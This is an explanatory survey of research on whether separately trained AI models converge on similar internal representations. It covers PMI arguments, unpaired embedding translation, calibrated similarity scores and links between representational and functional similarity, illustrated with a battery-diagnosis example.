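PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. P(a, b) is the probability of finding a and b together, and P(a) × P(b) is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. PMI is positive when a and b occur together more often than chance would predict, and negative when they occur together less often. The constant depends only on the mix of real and random pairs in training.

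Suppose a camera moves between a kitchen and a workshop and records one object per frame. Kettles, cups, saws and planks each appear in a quarter of the frames. The next frame comes from the same room 80% of the time, and the two objects in a room are equally likely. The probability of a kettle followed by a cup is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1. Training uses five real pairs for every four random ones, so the constant is log(5/4), or 0.22.

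| Pair | Probability in neighbouring frames | Probability in random frames | Ratio | PMI | Best dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kettle, cup | 0.1 | 0.0625 | 1.6 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| kettle, saw | 0.025 | 0.0625 | 0.4 | −0.92 | −0.69 |

One number per object is enough to produce these dot products, with 0.83 for the kettle and the cup and −0.83 for the saw and the plank. If someone writes down the name of the object in each frame, the names follow one another exactly as often as the corresponding pictures do. A learner that sees only the words will therefore find the same numbers, except that the plus and minus signs may be swapped.

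The one-to-one assumption is essential. Suppose the writer uses "thing" for both cups and planks. "Kettle" and "thing" then occur together with probability 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.125, as chance predicts, so their PMI is 0. The image learner still places the kettle with the cup, but the text learner finds no connection between "kettle" and "thing". As *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* points out, the one-to-one assumption makes the PMI table identical in every modality, so much of the convergence follows from the premises.

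The argument also requires each modality to record the same events equally often, but people photograph weddings far more often than tax returns. It assumes ample data and ideal training. Dot products must be able to reproduce the PMI table, which Huh and colleagues prove only under a smoothness condition they call somewhat strict. The proof covers contrastive learners, while the language models in their experiments learned by predicting text.

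"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports one case in which real data behaved much as its argument predicts. The paper counted how often colours occurred within four pixels of each other in a set of small photographs, computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each pair, and arranged the colours so that pairs with high PMI were close together. The arrangement resembled the one derived from human perception, as did arrangements based on two language models' vectors for 20 colour words. Colour is a favourable case because it varies along only a few dimensions and both pictures and text describe it well.

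Later theory covers more kinds of training. Balestriero and LeCun study joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn to give similar vectors to two views of one thing. They prove that JEPAs trained separately on different modalities learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their training pairs link the same states of the world. The proof assumes ideal training, a finite world and a solution that is unique up to rotation. Two captions of one scene make a suitable pair because they have only the scene in common. Next-token prediction instead pairs the start of a document with its continuation, and these also share an author and a style. Balestriero and LeCun argue, without a full proof for this case, that language models therefore use part of their vectors to encode style, which has no counterpart in images.

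Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study next-token prediction directly in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*. They invented pairs of artificial languages with the same abstract rules but different surface rules, so that a sentence in one could be translated into the other. They then trained a separate network on each language. In the networks' middle layers, a sentence and its translation had similar neighbours. The similarity was weaker near the input and output, and it was never perfect because the networks still needed surface details to predict the next word. By this account, models can share meaning without sharing every detail of how they represent it, which is less than the strong reading requires.

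### Limits that the authors acknowledged

Huh and colleagues recognised that real observations do not map one-to-one onto the underlying world. No description fully conveys a total solar eclipse, and no picture can express "I believe in the freedom of speech". They therefore suggest a weaker hypothesis, in which two models converge only as far as the information in their inputs overlaps and their capacities allow. In a preliminary test, they had a language model shorten detailed image descriptions to various lengths. Longer descriptions produced better agreement with vision models, as the weaker hypothesis predicts. They did not settle how much these limits matter in practice.

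Huh and colleagues also limited the hypothesis to systems that perform many tasks. A model that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and each may do best with shortcuts that suit only its own task. Fairly specialised models can still converge when they work in the same field. The Decoder's *Scientific AI models trained on different data are learning the same internal picture of matter* describes an MIT comparison of 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, which found similar representations despite different inputs and tasks. This doesn't contradict the protein and driving example, because all 59 are models of matter. In robotics, Huh and colleagues saw no standard way of representing the state of the world, partly because slow and expensive hardware limits the data.

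"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" lastly cautions that researchers' preferences could make models alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Researchers often want AI to reason like humans, and they favour designs that run well on existing chips. Common data and distillation could also make models alike, so a rising similarity score is not enough to show whether models are representing reality more accurately or only becoming more like one another.

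### Translating embeddings without paired examples

The strongest supporting result since 2024 comes from text embedding models and does not depend on a similarity score. These models, which search systems use to find relevant documents, turn each passage of text into one vector so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether someone could translate vectors from one model into another's space without knowing both models' vectors for even one text.

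"Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings" (2025) proposes the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It is narrower than the 2024 hypothesis because it covers only networks with the same training objective and modality. But it makes a stronger claim, that these networks' representations are so alike that a program can learn to translate between them from unmatched samples. The task resembles aligning two unlabelled star charts drawn at different angles. If the charts share the same pattern of clusters and gaps, that pattern alone can show which star is which.

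The translation program, vec2vec, received vectors for a million passages from each model, with no passage in both sets. It maps each model's vectors into a common space and then into the other model's space. It is trained to produce translations that a second network cannot tell from real vectors, to return a vector translated there and back to its starting point, and to preserve the similarities between passages. In one test, removing any component of the method cut accuracy from 91% to zero.

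Jha and colleagues measured success by translating a passage's vector and checking whether the nearest real vector in the target space belonged to the same passage. The table gives the range of results for pairs of models built on different underlying networks.

| Test material | Candidates | Correct match ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia answers and user questions, as in training | 8,192 | 82–100% |
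| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Training-type texts, to or from CLIP | 8,192 | 0–72% |

Random guessing would succeed about once in 8,192 attempts in most of these tests. Standard matching methods were almost never right on the first kind of material, even though Jha and colleagues gave them both models' vectors for the same passages. The translations also preserved enough content that, for some pairs of models, the researchers could recover some information from as many as 80% of a sample of company emails using only the translated vectors.

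This is good evidence that the embedding models arranged texts in much the same pattern. The pattern is unlikely to be an artefact of the similarity measure, because a false pattern would not let the program pick the right passage out of thousands. It was less dependable on unfamiliar material, such as medical records. Training was also sensitive to the random starting weights. Only 3 of 15 attempts to translate between two unrelated models succeeded within the allotted training time, and the main results come from the best of several attempts.

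The experiment provides less evidence about chat models that solve problems. Embedding models learn specifically to place texts of similar meaning together, so their developers intended some agreement about which texts are similar. Finding the right passage among 8,192 varied ones also doesn't require agreement on fine distinctions.

Translation between text models does not show that text and images lead to the same representation. Balestriero and LeCun tested whether they do by aligning DINOv2 with various text models, using one set of images and the captions of a different set. Their own 109-million-parameter model then ranked the correct caption first for 16.4% of test images on average, compared with 0.1% by chance, although results varied widely between attempts. No other text model they tried on this data, including a small Qwen language model, exceeded 0.3%. With a larger collection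 of images and captions, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model did align well with DINOv2. Text and image models can therefore have enough structure in common for translation without paired examples, but how easy that structure is to find depends on the training objective and the amount of data.

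## How the hypothesis has fared under stricter tests

The 2024 case for convergence between language and vision models relied on 1,024 captioned images and a score based only on each item's ten nearest neighbours. In 2026, several groups repeated the comparison with corrected scores, other measures and much larger collections. They found that text and image models share less than the strong reading of the hypothesis requires, though language models still look very similar to one another.

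### Global and local agreement after calibration

In February 2026, Gröger and colleagues applied their shuffling correction to 204 pairs of models, each with one vision model and one language model, using the original images and captions. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language model's ability, before and after the correction.

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before | Correlation after |
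|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | All pairwise similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Vectors, after rotating one model's to fit the other's | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour score | Each item's ten nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

By this account, much of the apparent growth in global similarity came from wider vectors and more layers. The trend in the neighbour score remained after calibration, but the models agreed only on which items were close, not on how close they were. A version of CKA that weights only short distances showed no agreement after calibration.

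Videos gave much the same result. Calibrated CKA between video models and language models showed no trend with model capacity. The neighbour score rose with the language model's ability, but only for the two larger video models. The smaller video models seemed to limit agreement however good the language model was.

Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed that networks converge to shared local neighbourhood relationships. They named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. It is a weaker claim than the original, because models can share neighbours without sharing their overall geometry. Gröger and colleagues call their hypothesis a refinement of the Platonic one, not a refutation. They also caution that nobody knows how high a similarity score must be to count as convergence.

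Defenders of global convergence have two replies. The first is that CKA is the wrong global measure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compares models by their minimum spanning trees, which link all the items together, without loops, using the smallest possible total length. Most of the links may be short, but each tree connects the whole collection, so the paper treats agreement between two trees as agreement on global structure. This agreement grows with model size. However, Shi and colleagues pointed out in October 2026 that a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. When they compared vision and language models, these links made up about 88% of the links the two trees shared. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly every pair of models, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they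 matched more often in larger models. The trees therefore add little to the evidence from neighbours.

The other, stronger reply concerns the calibration itself. CKA's chance level differs from layer to layer because it is higher where the vectors vary along more directions. Gröger and colleagues calibrated the highest score over all pairs of layers. The layers with the highest chance level therefore tend to set the threshold, even if the best real score came from other layers. An invented example shows the possible effect, using the chance levels as thresholds for simplicity.

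| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Best real score | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Chance level at the layer with that score | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Highest chance level at any layer | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Calibrated score, using that layer only | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Calibrated score, using the maximum over layers | 0.29 | 0.17 |

At the relevant layer, the larger model is more similar to the vision model than the smaller model is. Calibrating the maximum similarity across layers reverses this ranking, because the similarity expected by chance is high at another layer of the larger model.

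Shi and colleagues found this effect in real models. They measured the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with vision models in four families.

| Family | Before calibrating the maximum | After |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The calibrated trend kept its original direction in all four families when the layer was fixed in advance, at the middle or the end of the network. The trend also held for a version of CKA with a chance level of zero at every layer. The loss of the CKA trend is therefore not good evidence against global convergence.

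The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends do not establish global convergence, because each rests on only three model sizes, too few to rule out chance. The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the vectors. Huh and colleagues capped extreme values before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues left out that step for BLOOMZ, the middle-layer trend in CKA went from 0.70 to −1.00, and the trend in the neighbour score went from 0.84 to −0.92. The neighbour-score reversal makes the evidence for local convergence less secure than the calibration results suggest.

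### Which kind of agreement each score requires

Shi and colleagues argue that much of the dispute comes from groups testing different things. They call one criterion stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first must also pass the second. The main criteria then form a sequence, shown here from weakest to strongest.

| What two models must share | Where it appears |
|---|---|
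| Each item's nearest neighbours | The neighbour score, and the Aristotelian hypothesis |
| Each item's full ranking of the other items, from nearest to farthest | – |
| One ranking of all the distances in the collection | – |
| All distances, apart from a common scale | CKA |
| All distances exactly | The idealised argument of Huh and colleagues |

Two models that rank all distances alike must have the same spanning tree. But models can share a tree or share neighbours, either one without the other, so spanning trees are not a step in the main sequence. The original hypothesis makes a claim at the top of that sequence, but most of its evidence comes from the bottom.

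*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can judge whether the Platonic hypothesis is true until its proponents specify which differences between representations to ignore. The answer also depends on the inputs, since two models may arrange one set of inputs identically and another quite differently.

Vision and language models differ in which items they place closer together, not just in how they stretch the distances between items. If they differed only in stretching, like two maps of a city where one exaggerates the centre, a low CKA would hide a great deal of agreement, and a strong form of the hypothesis could survive. Shi and colleagues tested this possibility on 136 pairs of vision and language models. They first allowed a simple rescaling of one model's distances, and then any stretching that kept the distances in order. The extra freedom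 typically accounted for only about 0.1% more of the mismatch, or less.

### Larger collections of images and captions

A score based on ten neighbours is a coarse test when the dataset has only 1,024 items. In April 2026, Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 images and captions as starting points but searched for their neighbours among as many as 15 million others. They compared DINOv2, the vision model from the earlier studies, with a small OpenLLaMA language model. The score, which is the average fraction of their ten nearest neighbours that an image and its caption share, fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove, such as the same picture cropped slightly differently.

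Scores fell much less for pairs of models that work with the same kind of data. Two vision models, or two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. In these tests, the larger decline was therefore specific to comparisons between text and images, but Koepke and colleagues saw a similar decline when they compared text with video and with audio, in collections of up to 100,000 items.

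Agreement between text and images stayed steady as the collection grew if the neighbours compared were always the nearest 1% of items. Vision and language models seem to agree on the broad category an item belongs to but disagree about which items within it are most similar. The 2024 test used ten neighbours out of 1,024 items, which is also about 1%, so it measured agreement on broad categories. Koepke and colleagues make the same point about the Aristotelian hypothesis, whose "local" neighbourhoods covered 1% of the collection. Among a million items, better language models still agreed more with DINOv2 on the nearest 1%, but no longer on the ten nearest neighbours.

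Defenders can answer that a score of 0.008 is still far above chance, and that any two non-identical models will disagree if the test is fine enough. Shi and colleagues compared models on collections of 256 to 16,384 captioned images and attribute at least some of the decline to the finer test, which supports part of this reply. But the rate of decline depended heavily on which models they compared. The table shows the typical fall in score, calculated from their results, each time the collection doubles.

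| Pair | Fall per doubling |
|---|---|
| Unrelated models (chance) | 50% |
| A vision model and a language model | about 33% |
| Two vision models | about 14% |
| Two training runs of one language model | under 1% |

The language models in the last row share a design and training data and differ only in their random seeds, so comparing them reveals little about models from different laboratories. Koepke and colleagues have better evidence. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and had Google's Gemini write captions of various lengths. Within each class, they ranked all pairs of captions by distance in each language model, then correlated the rankings between models. For six language models from several families, the correlations were between 0.94 and 0.98. These models agreed even on fine distinctions, such as which descriptions of the same kind of dog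 were most alike.

Longer captions improved agreement between vision and language models, as Huh and colleagues had also found, but only up to 100 to 250 words. When all pairs of images were ranked, both within and across classes, agreement between a vision model and a language model reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two good vision models. Missing detail in the captions does not seem to be the main obstacle to closer agreement.

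This distinction is essential for the chemists with the failing battery because they are choosing among language models, and the gap between text and images gives them no reason to expect those models to differ. But the high correlations have a simpler explanation than a shared understanding of dogs. All six models were given the same captions, and captions with similar wording will tend to be neighbours in any of them. A stricter test would give each model a different paraphrase of each caption.

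Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend had continued. They tested 55 language models, including recent ones, on science questions, general knowledge, arithmetic and logic. If Huh and colleagues' trend held, models with higher scores would be more similar to DINOv2. For the recent models, the old trend line predicted similarity less accurately than assuming that every model had the average similarity. The trend partly continued when the researchers measured ability by common sense or text prediction. One reply is that the vision model limited the similarity. Similarity levelled off with all four sizes of DINOv2, but nobody has yet tested what happens when vision and language models improve together.

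### Why neighbours can match when distances do not

Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation for this mixture of agreement and disagreement in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, published in May 2026. They suggest that models share a list of which attributes each thing has, and that each model represents a thing by adding up one vector for each of the thing's attributes. Models differ in their vectors and in how much weight they give each attribute, and limited training data adds noise.

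Bangachev and colleagues prove that if the noise is small and the attribute vectors are close to perpendicular, the number of shared attributes nearly determines which things are neighbours, whatever weight a model gives each attribute. For example, suppose a kettle is metal, belongs in a kitchen and holds liquid. A pan is metal, belongs in a kitchen and is flat, while a saw is metal, belongs in a workshop and is sharp. If a model weights all attributes equally and represents them by perpendicular vectors, the cosine similarity of kettle and pan is 0.67, and that of kettle and saw is 0.33. If another model gives "kitchen" twice the weight, the figures become 0.83 and 0.24. The distances differ, but the pan is the kettle's nearest neighbour in both models because it shares more attributes with the kettle than the saw does.

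Researchers tested the idea on 24 models, which gave 30 sets of vectors because some models represent both text and images. For each set, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites every vector as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. If shared attributes are the source of similarity, the features should agree better than the original vectors do. The features usually did agree better, most clearly for pairs of models that handle different kinds of data or learned in different ways. For a few pairs that handled the same kind of data, the features agreed slightly less well. That also fits the theory, since such models may also share their weights and other tendencies, which the features leave out.

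Subtracting each model's average vector also increased agreement for every pair, so part of the difference between models is a constant offset that carries no information about individual items. Across all 435 pairs, agreement tended to be higher when both models were recent, had learned from a lot of data and worked with text. Language models from leading laboratories fit that description well, although the study tested no model larger than 4 billion parameters.

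If this explanation is right, low CKA between two laboratories' models is weak evidence that they reason differently about a problem, because they may represent the same attributes but weight them differently. Different weights could still matter to the chemists if they led one model to include a cause that the other ranked too low to mention, but a similarity score cannot show whether that happens.

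### Material far from the training data

Under this account, noise should be greatest for things that rarely appear in training, which fits the lower agreement that Bangachev and colleagues found on rarer English words. Agreement between language models and text embedding models fell roughly in line with one over the square root of a word's frequency. Statistical error shrinks with more data at the same rate, so a word that is 100 times rarer should have about ten times the noise. The pattern held when they tested only words that every model reads as a single token, and when they tested only nouns, only verbs or only adjectives.

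*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models much further from their training data. This is the MIT comparison of 59 scientific models that The Decoder described. Some of the models read molecules as strings of letters, and others process the positions of atoms in space. Many predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms, so the researchers could compare the models' similarity with their accuracy. On inorganic materials, which most of the atom-based models had trained on, the more accurate models were more similar to the best one. Inaccurate models differed from the best model and from one another.

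One version of MACE was an exception among models tested on small molecules. It predicted the molecules' energies well, but its representation had little in common with those of the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues suspect that it had found a solution that works only for a narrow range of chemistry, because a rival did much better on a more varied test. A model can therefore perform well on familiar problems without the common representation, though this one seems to have generalised less well.

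The results changed when the materials models were tested on large, complex molecules unlike those in the training data. Almost all of the models did badly, and almost all represented the molecules in nearly the same way, leaving out features that matter for the molecules' energy. On familiar materials, models with the same training data had resembled each other even if their designs differed, but on these molecules the resemblance was between models with the same design, even if they were trained on different data.

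In the scientific models, only the global measures of similarity rose for unfamiliar molecules. Agreement on nearest neighbours was lower, which is consistent with the results for rare words, where unfamiliarity also made models less alike. The scientific models shared a crude overall layout, but each placed individual molecules within it more or less in its own way.

Neither effect helps researchers studying something new. If the battery contains an electrolyte unlike any in the literature, several models may agree because they all lack the same information, and any disagreement may come from noise rather than different insights. Agreement between models is therefore least informative where the chemists most need it. Using models from several laboratories may not solve this problem, because design mattered more than data far from the training data, and the leading laboratories all build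 on the Transformer.

This last step extrapolates from models of matter to chatbots. Users can give a chatbot measurements and recent papers, which may make an unfamiliar problem more like those in its training data. The scientific evidence is also less clear than it looks. Edamadaka and colleagues did not calibrate their scores, so the tendency for more accurate models to be more similar could be partly an artefact. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Li and Walsh found almost no overlap between the neighbours of single atoms in two groups of models, including types that look very similar when researchers average over whole structures. As with images and captions, the models may agree only at a coarse level.

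### Whether similar structure means the same content

All of these tests compare patterns of similarity. In July 2026, Gilad Landau and Aviv Keren gave a fuller statement of the philosophers' side of the debate in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, where they argued that no such pattern can show what a model represents.

Their main argument comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose seeing a dog reliably produces a certain state in someone's brain, but seeing a horse in bad light can also produce it. If causes alone fixed the state's meaning, it would represent "dog, or horse in bad light", and the person could never mistake a horse for a dog. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. A theory of representation has to explain how a state can be wrong, and a correlation between states and inputs, however strong, cannot explain that.

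The same difficulty arises for two models with matching neighbours. Suppose each has an internal state that becomes active whenever a text describes corrosion in a battery. The state might represent corrosion, or it might represent whatever battery researchers call corrosion. The two descriptions fit the same texts unless the literature has mislabelled some other process as corrosion, and the models' similarity score would be just as high in either case. The chemists therefore cannot use a high score to determine whether the models are right or share the literature's mistake.

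A common answer in philosophy is that a state's function determines its content. On the best-known versions of this view, the function comes from evolution: a frog's state represents flies if it exists because it helped earlier frogs to catch them. AI models have no such history, so Landau and Keren turn to Nicholas Shea, who allows that learning and design can also give a state its function. Defenders of the Platonic hypothesis could use this account, since training keeps the internal states that lead to correct predictions. They would then have to show which states a model relies on and what its later layers do with them, which requires experiments on how the model works instead of comparisons of geometry. Even so, a language model is trained to predict what people write, so by this standard its states might represent "what researchers call corrosion" instead of corrosion itself.

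Models trained on large amounts of data may well develop similar and useful structures, and Landau and Keren accept that the evidence is compatible with this more modest claim. They deny only that such structures, by themselves, show that the models are converging on reality.

### What researchers now agree on about language models

None of the critics discussed above denies that separately trained language models from different laboratories arrange the same texts in similar ways, well above chance. The sharpest criticism concerns comparisons between text and images. Koepke and colleagues use the agreement among language models as a standard, and the agreement between text and images falls short of it.

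Despite this agreement, each network has its own axes, so using one model's vectors in another takes a translation step. In experiments by Doshi and colleagues, a single network that learned two artificial languages came to use some of the same directions for both when enough of its training sentences mixed the two. Separate training does not force two networks to share directions in this way.

A small study suggests that such translation can work between some models from different developers. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) trained networks to convert vectors between three models from Alibaba, Microsoft and Mistral. In a test with 20 questions, the converted vector was closest to the other model's vector for the same question 45–50% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Converting from Alibaba's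 model to one of Google's, which uses a different type of Transformer, worked no better than guessing. The percentages are rough because there were only 20 questions, but they suggest that design matters as well as data. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found high CKA even between untrained networks, and also attributes part of the similarity to shared design.

Researchers still disagree about whether the similarity extends to global geometry and whether it keeps growing as language models improve. They have tested open models, many of them small. Bangachev and colleagues note that leading models now have more than a trillion parameters, at least 250 times as many as the largest model in their study.

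## Whether similar representations lead to similar answers

The argument that several laboratories' models add little diversity holds only if models that represent a problem similarly also tend to answer it similarly. Researchers call two networks functionally similar if the same inputs lead to the same outputs, or to nearly the same probabilities, however the networks compute them. Neither representational nor functional similarity guarantees the other.

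### Three networks and three notes

Suppose three small networks each read a note about the failing battery and compute two numbers, one for signs of corrosion and one for signs of cracking. A final layer turns these numbers into a score. The answer is "corrosion" if the score is positive and "cracking" if it is negative.

Network A's final layer subtracts the second number in each vector from the first. Network B has the same vectors, but its final layer multiplies the second number by five before subtracting it. In network C, the first number is ten times as large as in A, and the final layer divides it by ten before subtracting the second.

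| Note | Vector in A and B | A's score | B's score | Vector in C | C's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | 2 | −2 | (30, 1) | 2 |
| 2 | (4, 1) | 3 | −1 | (40, 1) | 3 |
| 3 | (3, 4) | −1 | −17 | (30, 4) | −1 |

A and B have identical representations but disagree on two of the three notes. A and C would agree on any note, yet their CKA on these three is only 0.43. The nearest neighbour of note 1 is note 2 in A but note 3 in C.

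Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse the general case for linear networks with two layers of weights. If W₁ produces the vector and W₂ reads it, any reversible matrix Q gives a second network with the same output:

W₂W₁ = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)

The vectors can take almost any arrangement. In one example, they form the shape of an elephant. In another, a nonlinear network's vectors for 1,024 images of handwritten digits were rearranged into a picture of two elephants, without changing the network's answer to any training image.

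Training doesn't normally produce arbitrary representations, and Braun and colleagues offer a possible reason. They proved that the linear networks least disturbed by small random changes to their weights all have the same table of similarities between representations, which the training data determine. Requiring accuracy on new data or robustness to input noise doesn't force networks to share this table. If ordinary training favours weights that tolerate disturbance, networks that compute the same function could well end up with similar representations. Similar representations still wouldn't guarantee similar answers, because two networks' final layers can weigh the same vectors differently.

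### How close the outputs have to be

Language models compute the probability of each next token y after a text x from two vectors, f(x) for the text and g(y) for the token:

P(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

The sum runs over all tokens y′ in the vocabulary. If two models give exactly the same probabilities after every text, their text vectors can differ only by a reversible linear map, provided that the vectors have the same number of dimensions and vary in all of them. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) asked whether such a map must still approximately relate the vectors when the probabilities are only nearly the same.

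Whether similar representations lead to similar answers depends on how one measures the difference in probabilities. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), which weights each answer by its probability P in the first model. Suppose two models both give "corrosion" a probability of 99.8%. One gives "cracking" 0.19% and "gas build-up" 0.01%, and the other reverses these two probabilities. The KL divergence is only about 0.005, although the models differ by a factor of 19 on each alternative.

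Nielsen and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between two models' output distributions can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map comes close to matching their vectors. They built pairs of models that gave nearly all the probability to the same label but arranged the labels differently. As they lengthened the label vectors, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average correlation after the best linear matching stayed near 0.001. Similarly, two ordinary training runs of one image classifier had almost the same test loss, but one placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. These networks had only two numbers per vector for ten classes. In simpler experiments, wider networks had closer output distributions and more similar representations.

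*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) shows that two models' last-layer representations must be close to linearly related if a stricter measure, the logit distance, is small enough. This distance compares log-probabilities and counts every answer equally, however unlikely. It is about 4.2 for the two battery models because it includes their disagreement over cracking and gas. A small KL divergence can give the same guarantee only when it is roughly as small as the probability of the least likely token, which is at most 1 in 50,000 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

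In one distillation experiment, student networks learned to classify birds by matching a teacher's probabilities under the KL divergence. They classified the birds about as accurately as the teacher did, but a linear classifier could recover attributes such as crest colour from their vectors only slightly better than chance. Students trained to match the teacher's log-probabilities kept much more of this information.

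These theorems cover only the last layer, but they matter for the chemists because two models can agree almost perfectly on the obvious cause and still rank the unlikely causes differently. That ranking becomes important once the chemists have ruled out the obvious cause. The theorems also don't show that models with loosely similar vectors will give similar answers. Even if one linear map perfectly matches the models' text vectors and another perfectly matches their token vectors, the models can assign different probabilities, because the probabilities are guaranteed to match only if the two maps cancel each other out.

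### Where language models agree and where they diverge

*Convergence Without Understanding*, from May 2026, looks for this gap in real language models. It tests 16 models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The models have 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Most of the results come from the 14 smaller models, which form 91 pairs. For each problem, the researchers recorded the vectors at the last token of the prompt, just before the model began its answer.

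The researchers split each model's layers into two stages. The second stage began at the first layer where a simple classifier, given only that layer's vectors, could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between models, measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), was 0.875 in the first stage and 0.274 in the second. The drop was larger than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs of models. The researchers conclude that models take in a problem in similar ways but work out their answers differently.

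The measurement does not establish that conclusion. At the last token of the prompt, the final layers prepare the first token of the response, so two models could diverge there because they begin with different words, yet still reach the same answer. The paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

Models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed.

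| Problems | CKA | Neighbour score |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (0–4 of 14 models correct) | 0.897 | 0.645 |
| Easy (10–14 of 14 models correct) | 0.830 | 0.584 |

With 201 hard problems and vectors of 3,000 numbers, pure noise would give a CKA of about 0.94. The neighbour score is better evidence here because its chance level is at most 0.05.

The pattern was clear for science and misconceptions, almost absent for common sense, and reversed for mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The researchers suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work alike, while other subjects allow several approaches. On hard problems, the models' attention was spread more evenly over the text, which could leave them all with similar, uninformative vectors. If so, high similarity can be a sign that the models have all failed to process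 the problem well.

The paper also compared the similarity of models' vectors with whether their answers matched. Within pairs of models, CKA was 0.951 on problems where the two gave different answers and 0.906 where they gave the same one. The two sets of problems differed in size, which affects CKA, so similarity may not actually be higher when answers differ. But the comparison provides no evidence that similar vectors go with similar answers.

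Models also made little use of one signal they shared. A classifier trained on one model's vectors could predict with 66% accuracy whether another model would answer correctly, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that carried this signal changed just 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a test on more problems.

### Why untrained networks can look more alike

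In the paper, networks with random weights had a higher average CKA (0.864 against 0.612) and a higher neighbour score (0.592 against 0.435) than trained models. Since the untrained networks couldn't answer any of the questions, a raw score of 0.6 or 0.8 is no evidence that models share an understanding of a problem.

This is probably because attention in an untrained Transformer is spread almost evenly, so the final vector is roughly a random mixture of everything in the prompt. Problems that share many words then get similar vectors in any such network.

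Training lowers the score from 0.864 to 0.612, and the researchers infer that it drives models apart. But the lower score may reflect a more meaningful kind of agreement. Untrained networks can group problems only by features such as wording and length, whereas trained models may group them by topic or method. If two trained models agree on half of those groupings, they share more that matters than two untrained networks that agree on nearly all the wording. For the same reason, subtracting the untrained score from the trained one doesn't show that training contributed nothing.

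The result also depends on the models, the material and the measure. Cárdenas Piepereit compared small models from Alibaba and Google on pairs of related concepts.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| Neighbour score | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |

Training almost eliminated the similarity as measured by CKA, but at least tripled it as measured by the neighbour score. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the collapse in CKA to a few numbers in the trained vectors that are so large they outweigh the rest. That doesn't explain why training raised the neighbour score in one study but lowered it in the other, though the difference in material may. Long exam problems share a lot of wording, whereas the concept pairs were chosen to look different, which gave untrained networks little basis for similar representations.

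### Putting one model's vector into another

A more direct test of whether shared structure affects behaviour is to transfer an internal state between models. In experiments from August 2026, Cárdenas Piepereit did this for the three pairs of models in which vector conversion had worked, inserting a converted vector into the receiving model while it generated text.

The receiving model's only prompt was "Answer:". After a middle layer, the program replaced the vector at the end of this prompt with the converted vector for a question that only the other model had processed. The receiving model then generated 25 tokens. A trial succeeded if the generated text's vector was closer to the original question's vector than to those of the other 19 questions. The control trials used the vector for a different question.

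| From | To | Success | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B (Alibaba) | Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B (Alibaba) | Mistral-7B | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | Mistral-7B | 0% | 3.3% |

The one positive result, seven successes in 30 trials, is barely statistically significant. Even then, the receiving model usually didn't answer the question. The vector for "What is the square of 9?" led it to calculate a triangle's area, and the vector for a question about the wheels on a bicycle led it to write about animals' legs. At most, the transfer carried a general topic or type of question.

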